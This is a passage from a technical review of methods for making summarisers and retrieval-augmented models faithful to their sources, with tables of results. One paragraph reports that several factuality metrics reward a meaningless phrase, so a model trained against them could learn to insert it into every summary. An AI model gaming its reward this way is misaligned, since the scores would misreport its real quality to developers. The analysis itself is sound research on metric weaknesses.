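The main trial used an 11-billion-parameter model and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The first four columns of figures are percentages. Human raters judged whether the article supported the summary and whether the summary was salient, meaning that it captured the important information:

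| Training | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | Summary words found in article | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, entailed examples only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

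The share of supported summaries doubled, and raters found the shorter summaries more salient. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 37.6 to 34.8. This drop matters little, because raters considered only 23.6% of the references supported. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains facts that don't appear in the rest of the article.

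The classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters did. Of 100 summaries from the most faithful model, a majority of raters rejected 39, and 28 of those had only a small unsupported addition, such as a name, number or job title. One called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts learned elsewhere, and training cannot remove errors that the reward does not penalise.

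### Contrasting correct and corrupted summaries

Training can also show the model specific mistakes to avoid. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, created wrong summaries in four ways:

- They swapped a name for another of the same type from the article.
- They deleted names or relations and had a model fill the gaps without the article.
- They cut a reference summary short and had a summariser finish it with the article.
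- They collected the summariser's own outputs in which it had assigned a low probability to a name or number.

CLIFF adds a contrastive term to the ordinary supervised loss. For two correct summaries i and j of one article, the term is

−log[ exp( s(i, j) ) / Σ_k exp( s(i, k) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for two summaries, and k runs over all the other summaries of the article, correct and corrupted. The second correct summary is the reference summary translated into German and back. The loss falls when the vectors of correct summaries move closer together and those of corrupted summaries move away from them.

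The summariser's own low-confidence outputs were among the most effective negative examples. In one summary, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to the "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was right but absent from the article. Selecting low-confidence outputs therefore picks out false additions and tends to miss true ones, so it improves factual accuracy more than strict faithfulness to the article.

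Human judges compared these summaries with those of a model that had only supervised training. On XSum, they found CLIFF's more factual in 31.3% of cases and less factual in 7.0%. On CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries copy more from their articles, the figures were 20.0% and 2.3%. CLIFF's summaries were somewhat less informative on XSum, where judges rated them worse in 13.0% of cases and better in 8.7%, but more informative on CNN/Daily Mail.

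Cao and Wang also tried summaries of other articles as negatives. This worked about as well on CNN/Daily Mail but less well on XSum, where the new summaries were more factual in 21.7% of cases and less factual in 10.3%. As with unrelated images in mDPO, an off-topic summary may be too easy to reject. The method also helped newer models less. When Duong and colleagues adapted it to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, AlignScore rose from 56.3 to 57.5 on XSum and fell from 46.9 to 45.6 on PubMed, a collection of medical papers.

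### Writing rejected summaries with less of the source

SCOPE, the method that Duong and colleagues propose, produces mistakes by weakening the model's access to the source. They first fine-tune a model on half of the training data. For each source in the other half, they write a rejected summary one token at a time, drawing each token from

(1 − ν) · p_tuned( next token | source, text so far ) + ν · p_pretrained( next token | text so far )

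With ν = 0.5, about half of the tokens come from a model that has no access to the source. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference summary over the resulting text. SCOPE does the reverse of context-aware decoding to create examples of what the model should avoid.

Results for LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters were:

| Dataset | AlignScore, supervised | AlignScore, context-aware decoding | AlignScore, SCOPE | ROUGE-L, supervised | ROUGE-L, SCOPE |
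|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (chat messages) | 80.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| XSum | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PubMed | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

GPT-4 also judged SCOPE's summaries more faithful than the supervised model's on all three datasets. Duong and colleagues ran their human evaluation on a related task, describing tables in words. Annotators found SCOPE's descriptions more faithful in 40.0% of 125 cases and less faithful in 15.2%.

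The XSum result is surprising because the preferred summaries there are the references, most of which contain unsupported facts, so imitating them can hardly explain the gain. The model more likely learned to avoid the kind of text in the rejected summaries. The large fall in ROUGE-L fits this explanation, since the model also moved away from the references.

Dilution worked best at values of ν between 0.4 and 0.6. At low values, the rejected summaries were so close to the model's normal output that DPO made both the chosen and rejected summaries less likely, and the text became repetitive. At high values, the two were easy to tell apart and the model learned little.

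Even in that range, a model might identify a rejected summary by its shifts in topic, without using the source. Testing the model with swapped sources could show whether it does.

Choi and colleagues' method, model-based preference optimization (MPO), generates both summaries from the same source but changes how the model picks its words. The preferred summary comes from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries as it writes. The rejected one comes from random sampling, at a temperature of 5 for GPT-J and 1 for two other models. A temperature of τ divides the log-odds between any two tokens by τ, so a high temperature weakens the influence of the source, but it also weakens the influence of the model's grammar and general knowledge by the same factor. GPT-J's summaries of Reddit posts had an AlignScore of 89.2 with beam search and 24.7 at temperature 5, so the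 pairs largely contrast a sensible summary with a garbled one.

MPO nevertheless raised AlignScore on Reddit posts from 89.2 to 91.6 for GPT-J, from 87.9 to 92.1 for Mistral 7B and from 84.9 to 85.3 for LLaMA 2. Human evaluators preferred MPO to DPO trained on human preferences in 51 of 100 cases, but this does not show that the two methods are equally good, because the researchers had chosen 50 cases in which AlignScore favoured MPO and 50 in which it favoured DPO. The test is more useful for judging AlignScore, which the evaluators agreed with in 69 of the 100 cases.

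Each repeat of MPO made the summaries copy more from the posts, and by the third round one summary was almost the same as its post's title. Using preference pairs whose two summaries were too similar did far more damage. When greedy decoding supplied the rejected summaries, AlignScore fell to 52.0 and ROUGE-L to below 1.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses pairs with similar wording, so that style is a weaker clue to which summary is better. It keeps a pair only if all the chosen metrics agree. This filters out the errors of any single metric, but not errors that all of them share.

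### Separating faithfulness from copying

A summariser that copies a sentence word for word can hardly contradict its source, although it may still mislead by leaving out context. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more common as models rephrase more. A method can therefore raise a model's faithfulness score by teaching it to copy, even if the model gets no better at rewording the source.

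Researchers usually measure copying in two ways. Coverage is the percentage of summary words that also occur in the source, and density reflects the length of the copied passages. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, use coverage to build a control. They sorted the training examples in Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, by how much each headline copied, and trained a separate model on each quarter. Human annotators then judged headlines for 200 articles:

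| Control model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |

These four points form a curve that shows the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. The next table compares other models with that curve, using straight lines between the points:

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at same coverage | Difference |
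|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on all data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Drop training examples with high loss | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Train only on words a metric accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes one headline from each control model and uses a classifier to choose the least copied one that seems faithful. With only 200 articles, its lead of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

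Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their Gigaword figures support a weaker claim. Dropping high-loss examples raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, of which the 3.4-point rise in coverage explains only about 0.6 on this part of the curve. However, neither method beat the control of simply training on a suitable quarter of the data.

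The same reasoning applies to the entailment reward, which raised coverage by 6 points. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, that much extra copying would add less than 5 points of faithfulness, while the share of summaries that raters considered supported rose by 29 points. Although the datasets differ, copying is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

Heavy copying is not necessary for faithfulness. When annotators' judgements were used to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four control headlines, faithfulness was 98.0% and coverage was only 63.6.

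### What the metrics miss

An entailment metric estimates whether the source supports the summary, so it does not penalise omissions. A question-answering metric generates questions from one text and checks whether the other gives the same answers. QuestEval does this in both directions, so it can detect missing information, but its questions cover only names and nouns. If a source states that sales fell because prices rose, and the summary reverses cause and effect, the questions "What fell?" and "What rose?" still have the same answers.

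Metrics may also reward copying directly. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that density, a measure of how much a summary copies word for word from its source, matched human judgements of faithfulness about as well as metrics trained to assess faithfulness.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics with edits to summaries that should change the scores predictably. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected a summary's errors. For most of the others, adding random sentences from the source to an incorrect summary raised the score at least as much as correcting it did.

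They also found a response-only reward in four of the metrics, including AlignScore. The fragment "the document discusses" on its own scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as fixing the summary's errors. A policy trained against such a metric could learn to add the phrase to every summary. SCOPE and MPO do not train on AlignScore directly, which makes this less likely, but their results depend heavily on that metric.

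Choosing summaries by a metric can also inflate their scores on that metric. Cao and Wang used an entailment metric, FactCC, to pick the best of several candidate summaries on XSum. This raised the FactCC score from 23.9 to 38.5, while CLIFF reached 25.5. Yet human judges found that CLIFF improved factual accuracy more.

GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was the most robust judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. The added phrases had little effect on its scores, and it scored corrected summaries higher. But its scores also depended partly on knowledge from outside the source. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one 0.2% of the time when the source was accurate, and 3.1% of the time when the source contained a false claim and the unsupported summary was true.

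### Recent models

Modern summarisers make subtler errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) concludes that entailment metrics now catch swapped names and reversed negations, but that changed quantities, reversed causes and misordered events remain hard to detect reliably. Training methods still depend on such metrics. For example, *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen models to summarise dialogues, then uses GRPO to reward factual consistency and agreement with human preferences.

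*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 clinical trials. The models wrote 1,800 summaries in all, with separate ones for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Supplying related facts from a medical knowledge graph raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. This improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than the gain Ramprasad and Wallace obtained on several metrics by adding a meaningless phrase.

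## Retrieval trials: answering from the supplied documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for text relevant to a question and adds it to a language model's prompt, giving the model information it may not have learned in training. Unlike a summary, an answer should match this text only if the text is right or the user asked what it contains. Some researchers therefore train models to follow the supplied documents, while others train them to weigh the documents against what they learned in training, which can require the opposite answer.

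### Changing a fact in the document

If a document gives Paris as the capital of France and a model answers "Paris", the answer could have come from the document or from memory. Knowledge-conflict tests such as NQ-Swap distinguish the two by changing "Paris" to, say, "Lyon" throughout the document and checking whether the model then answers "Lyon".

Let P_c be the share of answers that match the altered document and P_o the share that match the original fact. The memorisation ratio is

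M_R = P_o / ( P_c + P_o )

If 60% of answers match the altered document, 20% match the original fact and 20% match neither, M_R is 25%. The ratio leaves out refusals and misreadings, so it can fall even if the model doesn't follow the document more often.

The result depends heavily on how the document presents the false fact. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt was a single false sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi playing basketball, followed by the start of the same sentence, the base models completed it with the false fact 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a longer passage supported the false fact with invented details, the base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models 88% to 99%.

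Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept unsupported false claims. Tuning may also make them less likely to repeat text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and when a sentence is being repeated, the most likely next word is the one that came next before. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that models usually follow a single source, and four of the five did so 94% to 100% of the time.

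### ConFiQA

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a benchmark of such conflicts called ConFiQA. They collected facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, because models are likely to know them. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject, and a program then replaced the key name with another of the same type. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions:

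- one fact, which the passage changes
- a chain of two to four facts, one of which the passage changes
- a chain of two to four facts, all of which the passage changes

One question is what currency is used in the country where the film *Gully Boy* was made. The real answer is the Indian rupee, but in the altered passage the film is American, so the expected answer is the US dollar.

On single-fact questions, Llama 2 7B followed the altered passage 61.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Llama 3 8B and 12.1% for GPT-4o. Bi and colleagues suggest that models become less faithful to context as their size increases and their training improves, but call for more experiments to confirm this.

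A stronger model might also score worse for other reasons. The *Gully Boy* passage describes an American film in Hindi about a rapper from Mumbai, and it contains the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the program matched "in" as an abbreviation of India. A careful reader would distrust the passage. The scoring also counts an answer as faithful only if it leaves out the original fact, so a model that reported the passage's claim and then pointed out the error would fail.

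The question is ambiguous because it asks about the world, not the passage. Bi and colleagues presented the passage as something Bob said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". For Qwen2-7B, this change alone raised the share of faithful answers from 24% to 58%. The model could evidently read the passage but often did not base its answer on it.

### Context-DPO

The training method, Context-DPO, applies the standard DPO loss to pairs of responses to an altered passage. The preferred response follows the altered facts step by step, stating that *Gully Boy* comes from the United States and that the country's currency is the US dollar. The rejected response follows the real facts to the Indian rupee. Both responses come from sentence templates, so they differ little apart from the facts.

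The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the altered passage. The first four columns of figures are for single-fact questions, and the last two are for chains in which every fact was changed:

| Model | Untuned | "Bob's opinion" prompt | Supervised | Context-DPO | Chains, untuned | Chains, Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
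| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues report average relative gains of 35% for Llama 2, 78% for Llama 3, 151% for Mistral and 280% for Qwen2. The Llama 3 figure appears to be an error, since their results imply about 99%. The largest percentages partly reflect low starting points. Supervised training on the preferred responses changed the scores by about two points at most, which they attribute to the lack of a contrasting response. The training may also have been too weak to change the model much.

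These pairs allow a response-only shortcut. The preferred response is always false and the rejected one always true, so a model could lower the loss by learning to favour false statements whatever the passage contains. Adding each original passage with the labels reversed would rule this out, as opposite labels do for the two bus photographs. Bi and colleagues checked for a general loss of accuracy using TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions without supplying passages. Scores changed by at most 2.2 points, so the models had not learned to prefer falsehoods in general. Testing them on the unaltered passages would check for the shortcut more directly.

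To study the model's workings, they measure the probability of the first word where the two answers differ. If the passage supports "United States" and the model's memory supports "United Kingdom", they measure the second word, since both answers start with "United". Across 2,000 questions from MQuAKE, a test of edited facts, training raised the average probability of the passage's word by 17 to 21 percentage points. This shows that the preference for the passage is present in the probabilities as well as in the final answers, but not which parts of the model produce it.

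Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested deliberate conflicts and did not validate the method extensively on typical retrieval tasks. Even on other conflict tests, the evidence of transfer is mixed. In their own trials, Qwen2's rate of following altered passages from Natural Questions rose from 55% to 93%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* retrained Context-DPO on newer models and found little transfer. It also tested CANOE, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards answers for following the supplied text. Both methods trained on part of ConFiQA. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent on the remaining chains, on FaithEval, whose passages lead to conclusions that contradict common knowledge, and on a version of SQuAD that also contains altered facts:

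| Model and training | ConFiQA, every fact changed | FaithEval | Altered SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Context-DPO | 67.7 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CANOE | 74.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 12.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Context-DPO | 28.3 | 31.8 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CANOE | 85.7 | 44.9 | 42.5 |

Context-DPO tripled Llama's score on ConFiQA but barely changed its scores on the other two tests, so the model may have learned something specific to ConFiQA's passages or templates. CANOE improved scores on all the tests, though its gains were also much larger on ConFiQA. For Qwen3-8B, CANOE raised exact-match accuracy on FaithEval from 23.8% to 60.2%. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping words rose only from 55.5 to 70.3, so part of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answers.

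### Reliance on context during instruction tuning

Models may begin to neglect their documents before preference tuning starts. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three 7-billion-parameter models during supervised instruction tuning. They tested responses to context that conflicted with what the models had already learned, using altered biographies, invented world events, and famous sayings that the model had to finish with an unexpected word. For Llama 2, the average share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks rose throughout.

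Neither memorisation of the tested facts nor a shortage of examples with context fully explained the fall. About 5% of Alpaca, one of the training sets, mentioned countries or their capitals, but reliance on context still fell on questions about capitals after the researchers removed those examples. It also fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca that included context.

The fall nearly disappeared when they removed the quarter of these examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. In those examples, the context repeats facts the model has already learned. For example, an answer that requires the context might start with a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6, while an answer the model has already learned starts at 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. At first, the unfamiliar example has far more influence and trains the model to use the context. Once the unfamiliar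 answer reaches a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.05, and the familiar example has more influence. The model can reduce the loss on the familiar example by raising the answer's probability without using the context. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur in a simplified one-layer network, where attention moves first towards the context and then back towards the subject of the question.

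These familiar examples resemble the photographs that a model has little reason to use during supervised training, because it can guess the answer from the question. The problem can therefore start without preference tuning, although Goyal and colleagues did not test whether preference tuning makes it worse. The fall is also relative to an early peak, and Llama 2 still finished slightly above its starting point. Pandere and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning either, because developers usually apply both instruction tuning and preference tuning to the chat models they release.

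The mix of training data seems to matter more than whether it includes documents at all. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt used the chat format. In the 2024 version, they reported that few instructions in three common training sets depended on such text, and that marking those few improved performance on tasks with context.

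Training with relevant documents can instead make models rely more on the supplied text and less on memory, as Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on difficult exam questions. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were from the right field. More relevant documents in training improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when the test documents were missing or misleading. Their results may differ from those of Goyal and colleagues because the models could already answer fewer of the questions from memory.

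Goyal and colleagues also added altered documents to the training data, paired with answers that followed them. Adding a set 10% of the size of Alpaca improved results on altered biographies but not on the sayings. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD passages fell from 76% to 62%. Training on altered facts can thus teach a model to follow one kind of document while making it worse at answering from documents that agree with what it has already learned.

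### When the document may be wrong

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work on six models. In more than 60% of cases, the models failed to give answers they had learned in training when the prompt contained other text, even if that text was irrelevant.

Suppose a model learned in training that a city's buses are red, and a retrieved notice reads "The city's buses are blue". The city may have repainted its buses since then, or the notice may be wrong. The right answer depends on the request as well as on the facts:

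| Request | Buses repainted | Notice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour does the notice give?" | Blue | Blue |
| "What colour are the buses now?" | Blue | Red |

Preference pairs built like those in Context-DPO would favour "blue" in all four cases, while pairs built to reward true answers would favour "red" in the last one. The second request and the notice are worded identically in both columns, so no model can answer correctly in both without further evidence. If the notice were right in three quarters of the training examples, DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of log 3 in favour of "blue", whichever case the model faced.

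The best choice depends on how reliable the two sources are. Let d be the chance that the document is right and m the chance that the model's memory is right. If their errors are independent, and exactly one of the two answers is correct, the chance that the document is the correct one is

d(1 − m) / [ d(1 − m) + m(1 − d) ]

With d = 0.8 and m = 0.9, this is 0.31, so the model should answer "red". If the notice came from the transport authority and d were 0.97, it would be 0.78, and the model should answer "blue". The document deserves more trust whenever d is greater than m. The date, the publisher and other documents can help to estimate d. For a fact that changes often, m should fall as the model ages. The model could also report both answers and explain the disagreement, but ConFiQA would count that as a failure.

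*Task Matters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that vary the task but keep the underlying facts constant. Conflicts did little harm on tasks that needed little knowledge and much more on tasks that needed a lot. Encouraging models to rely more on the context helped on some tasks and hurt on others. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) proposes making the level of reliance adjustable because documents vary in quality.

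### RPO: learning when to prefer memory

In *RPO*, Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) try to teach this judgement through a form of preference tuning called retrieval preference optimization. They had a model answer each training question with and without retrieved text, kept only the questions where exactly one answer was right, and made that answer the preferred response. The preferred response comes from the document in some pairs and from memory in others, so a model can't fit the labels by always trusting one source.

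The loss adds a term for the document to the DPO margin:

−log σ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) + s · b )

b = ( β / |D| ) · log( π(D|x) / π_ref(D|x) )

Here h is the implicit reward of an answer given the question x and the retrieved text D, and |D| is the length of D in tokens. The sign s is +1 if the document led to the right answer and −1 if the model's memory did. The term trains the model to assign a higher probability to useful documents, given the question, and a lower one to misleading documents.

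The new term contains neither answer, so the model can lower the loss by adjusting b without changing which answer it prefers. Dividing by length limits this effect, so at β = 0.1, doubling the probability of every token in the document adds only 0.07 to the margin. The trained model doesn't calculate b when it answers, so any benefit has to come from changes to the weights that also affect its answers.

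In DPO, the partition functions cancel whenever the loss scores both answers under the same prompt, even if the answers were generated from different prompts. Yan and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO suits retrieval badly, partly because the partition functions no longer cancel when only one answer was generated with the documents. But the DPO baseline in their experiments scores both answers under the full prompt, so the partition functions still cancel.

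Accuracy for Llama 2 7B, in percent, was:

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, all documents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 18.6 |
| Supervised | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 | 19.5 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 19.3 |
| Supervised, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 | 23.5 |

On Natural Questions, the source of the training data, supervised training and DPO account for 21.5 of the 23.3 points gained. The document term adds 1.0 to 5.9 points on each of the four ordinary tests.

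The last column is the most direct test of the method's purpose. When every document was wrong, RPO's accuracy was 4.2 points higher than DPO's, but it still answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the model can't fall back on facts it never learned. Its accuracy on the same questions without documents would show how many errors it could have avoided.

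### FaithfulRAG: two kinds of error

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, distinguish two errors a model can make when a document contradicts its memory. In an over-confidence error, the model ignores the document and gives its remembered answer. In an incorrect-match error, it takes the wrong answer from the document. For example, a model might remember that a city's buses are red when the supplied notice reads "The city's buses are blue and its trams are green". If the model is asked about the buses, "red" is an over-confidence error and "green" is an incorrect-match error.

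They measured both on altered versions of MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, and SQuAD. The figures are percentages:

| Method | MuSiQue, over-confidence | MuSiQue, incorrect match | SQuAD, over-confidence | SQuAD, incorrect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Prompt to follow the document | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Decoding that favours the document | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

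Both remedies made the model drop its remembered answer more often, but the model did not always replace it with the right one. With the decoding method, the two kinds of error together rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. A memorisation ratio would still have improved, because it leaves out answers that match neither fact.

Zhang and colleagues say that incorrect matches result from accepting the context uncritically, but their tests seem to count the document's altered fact as the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% on both tests without documents, and 68% and 70% with them. Incorrect matches are therefore mostly misreadings, and a model that rightly rejected a false document would lose points.

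FaithfulRAG prompts the model in several steps without retraining it. The model first lists what it needs to know to answer the question, writes a short passage from memory and extracts separate facts from that passage. The system then finds the parts of the document most similar to those facts, which are the parts most likely to confirm or contradict them. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether they are enough, adds more of the document if necessary and answers again.

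For Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure raised accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on altered MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on altered SQuAD. It also raised accuracy on the unaltered versions by 1.3 and 1.4 points, while context-aware decoding lowered it. The procedure requires several calls to the model for each question. Asking the model only to reason step by step averaged 64.8% over four tests, compared with 81.9% for the full method. Zhang and colleagues think that unguided reasoning makes the model less likely to rely on a document that contradicts what it learned in training.

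*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* found smaller and less consistent gains from FaithfulRAG, which raised Llama's exact-match accuracy on altered SQuAD from 46.0% to 50.2% but lowered it on FaithEval from 53.1% to 49.1%.

### Signs of conflict inside the model

A model could ignore a document because it doesn't detect that the document conflicts with its memory, or because it detects the conflict and still relies on memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* looks for evidence in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers gave models statements that agreed or conflicted with their knowledge, and the hidden states formed two visibly separate groups. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence between the groups was 0.32 at the second layer and 0.66 at the thirty-second. Irrelevant text made the groups harder to tell apart.

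They then trained probes, small networks that predict from a hidden state whether the statement conflicts with the model's knowledge. The probes were 97% to 98% accurate on new examples from MQuAKE, which supplied their training data, and 80% to 89% accurate on ConFiQA, FaithEval and SQuAD. The paper describes the two groups as linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary could divide them. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies on a plot that distorts distances and on probes with several layers, which can learn curved boundaries.

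The same team built a method called ProbeRAG that marks the conflicting statements and trains the model to pay more attention to them. On FaithEval, scored with partial credit for overlapping words, Llama got 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random and 74.4 with a well-trained one, so the information in the hidden states helps the model follow a document. However, accuracy fell when the attention term had too much weight in training.

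Pandere and colleagues tested causes more directly by switching off attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Disabling the five heads most important for using context lowered the rate at which base models followed the false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points. Disabling five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Mostly the same heads mattered in the tuned models. This suggests that tuning changes how strongly a model uses its mechanism for reading context but doesn't replace it, which may be why a modest amount of further training, or a reworded question, can restore so much reliance on the document.

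Neither result shows that a model can identify the correct source. In tests such as ConFiQA, the statement that conflicts with memory is also false, so a probe could succeed by detecting conflict, falsehood or implausibility. If a city has recently repainted its buses blue, "The buses are blue" conflicts with the model's memory but is true. Testing the probes on many recent changes, alongside invented ones, would show whether the hidden states distinguish an update from an error.
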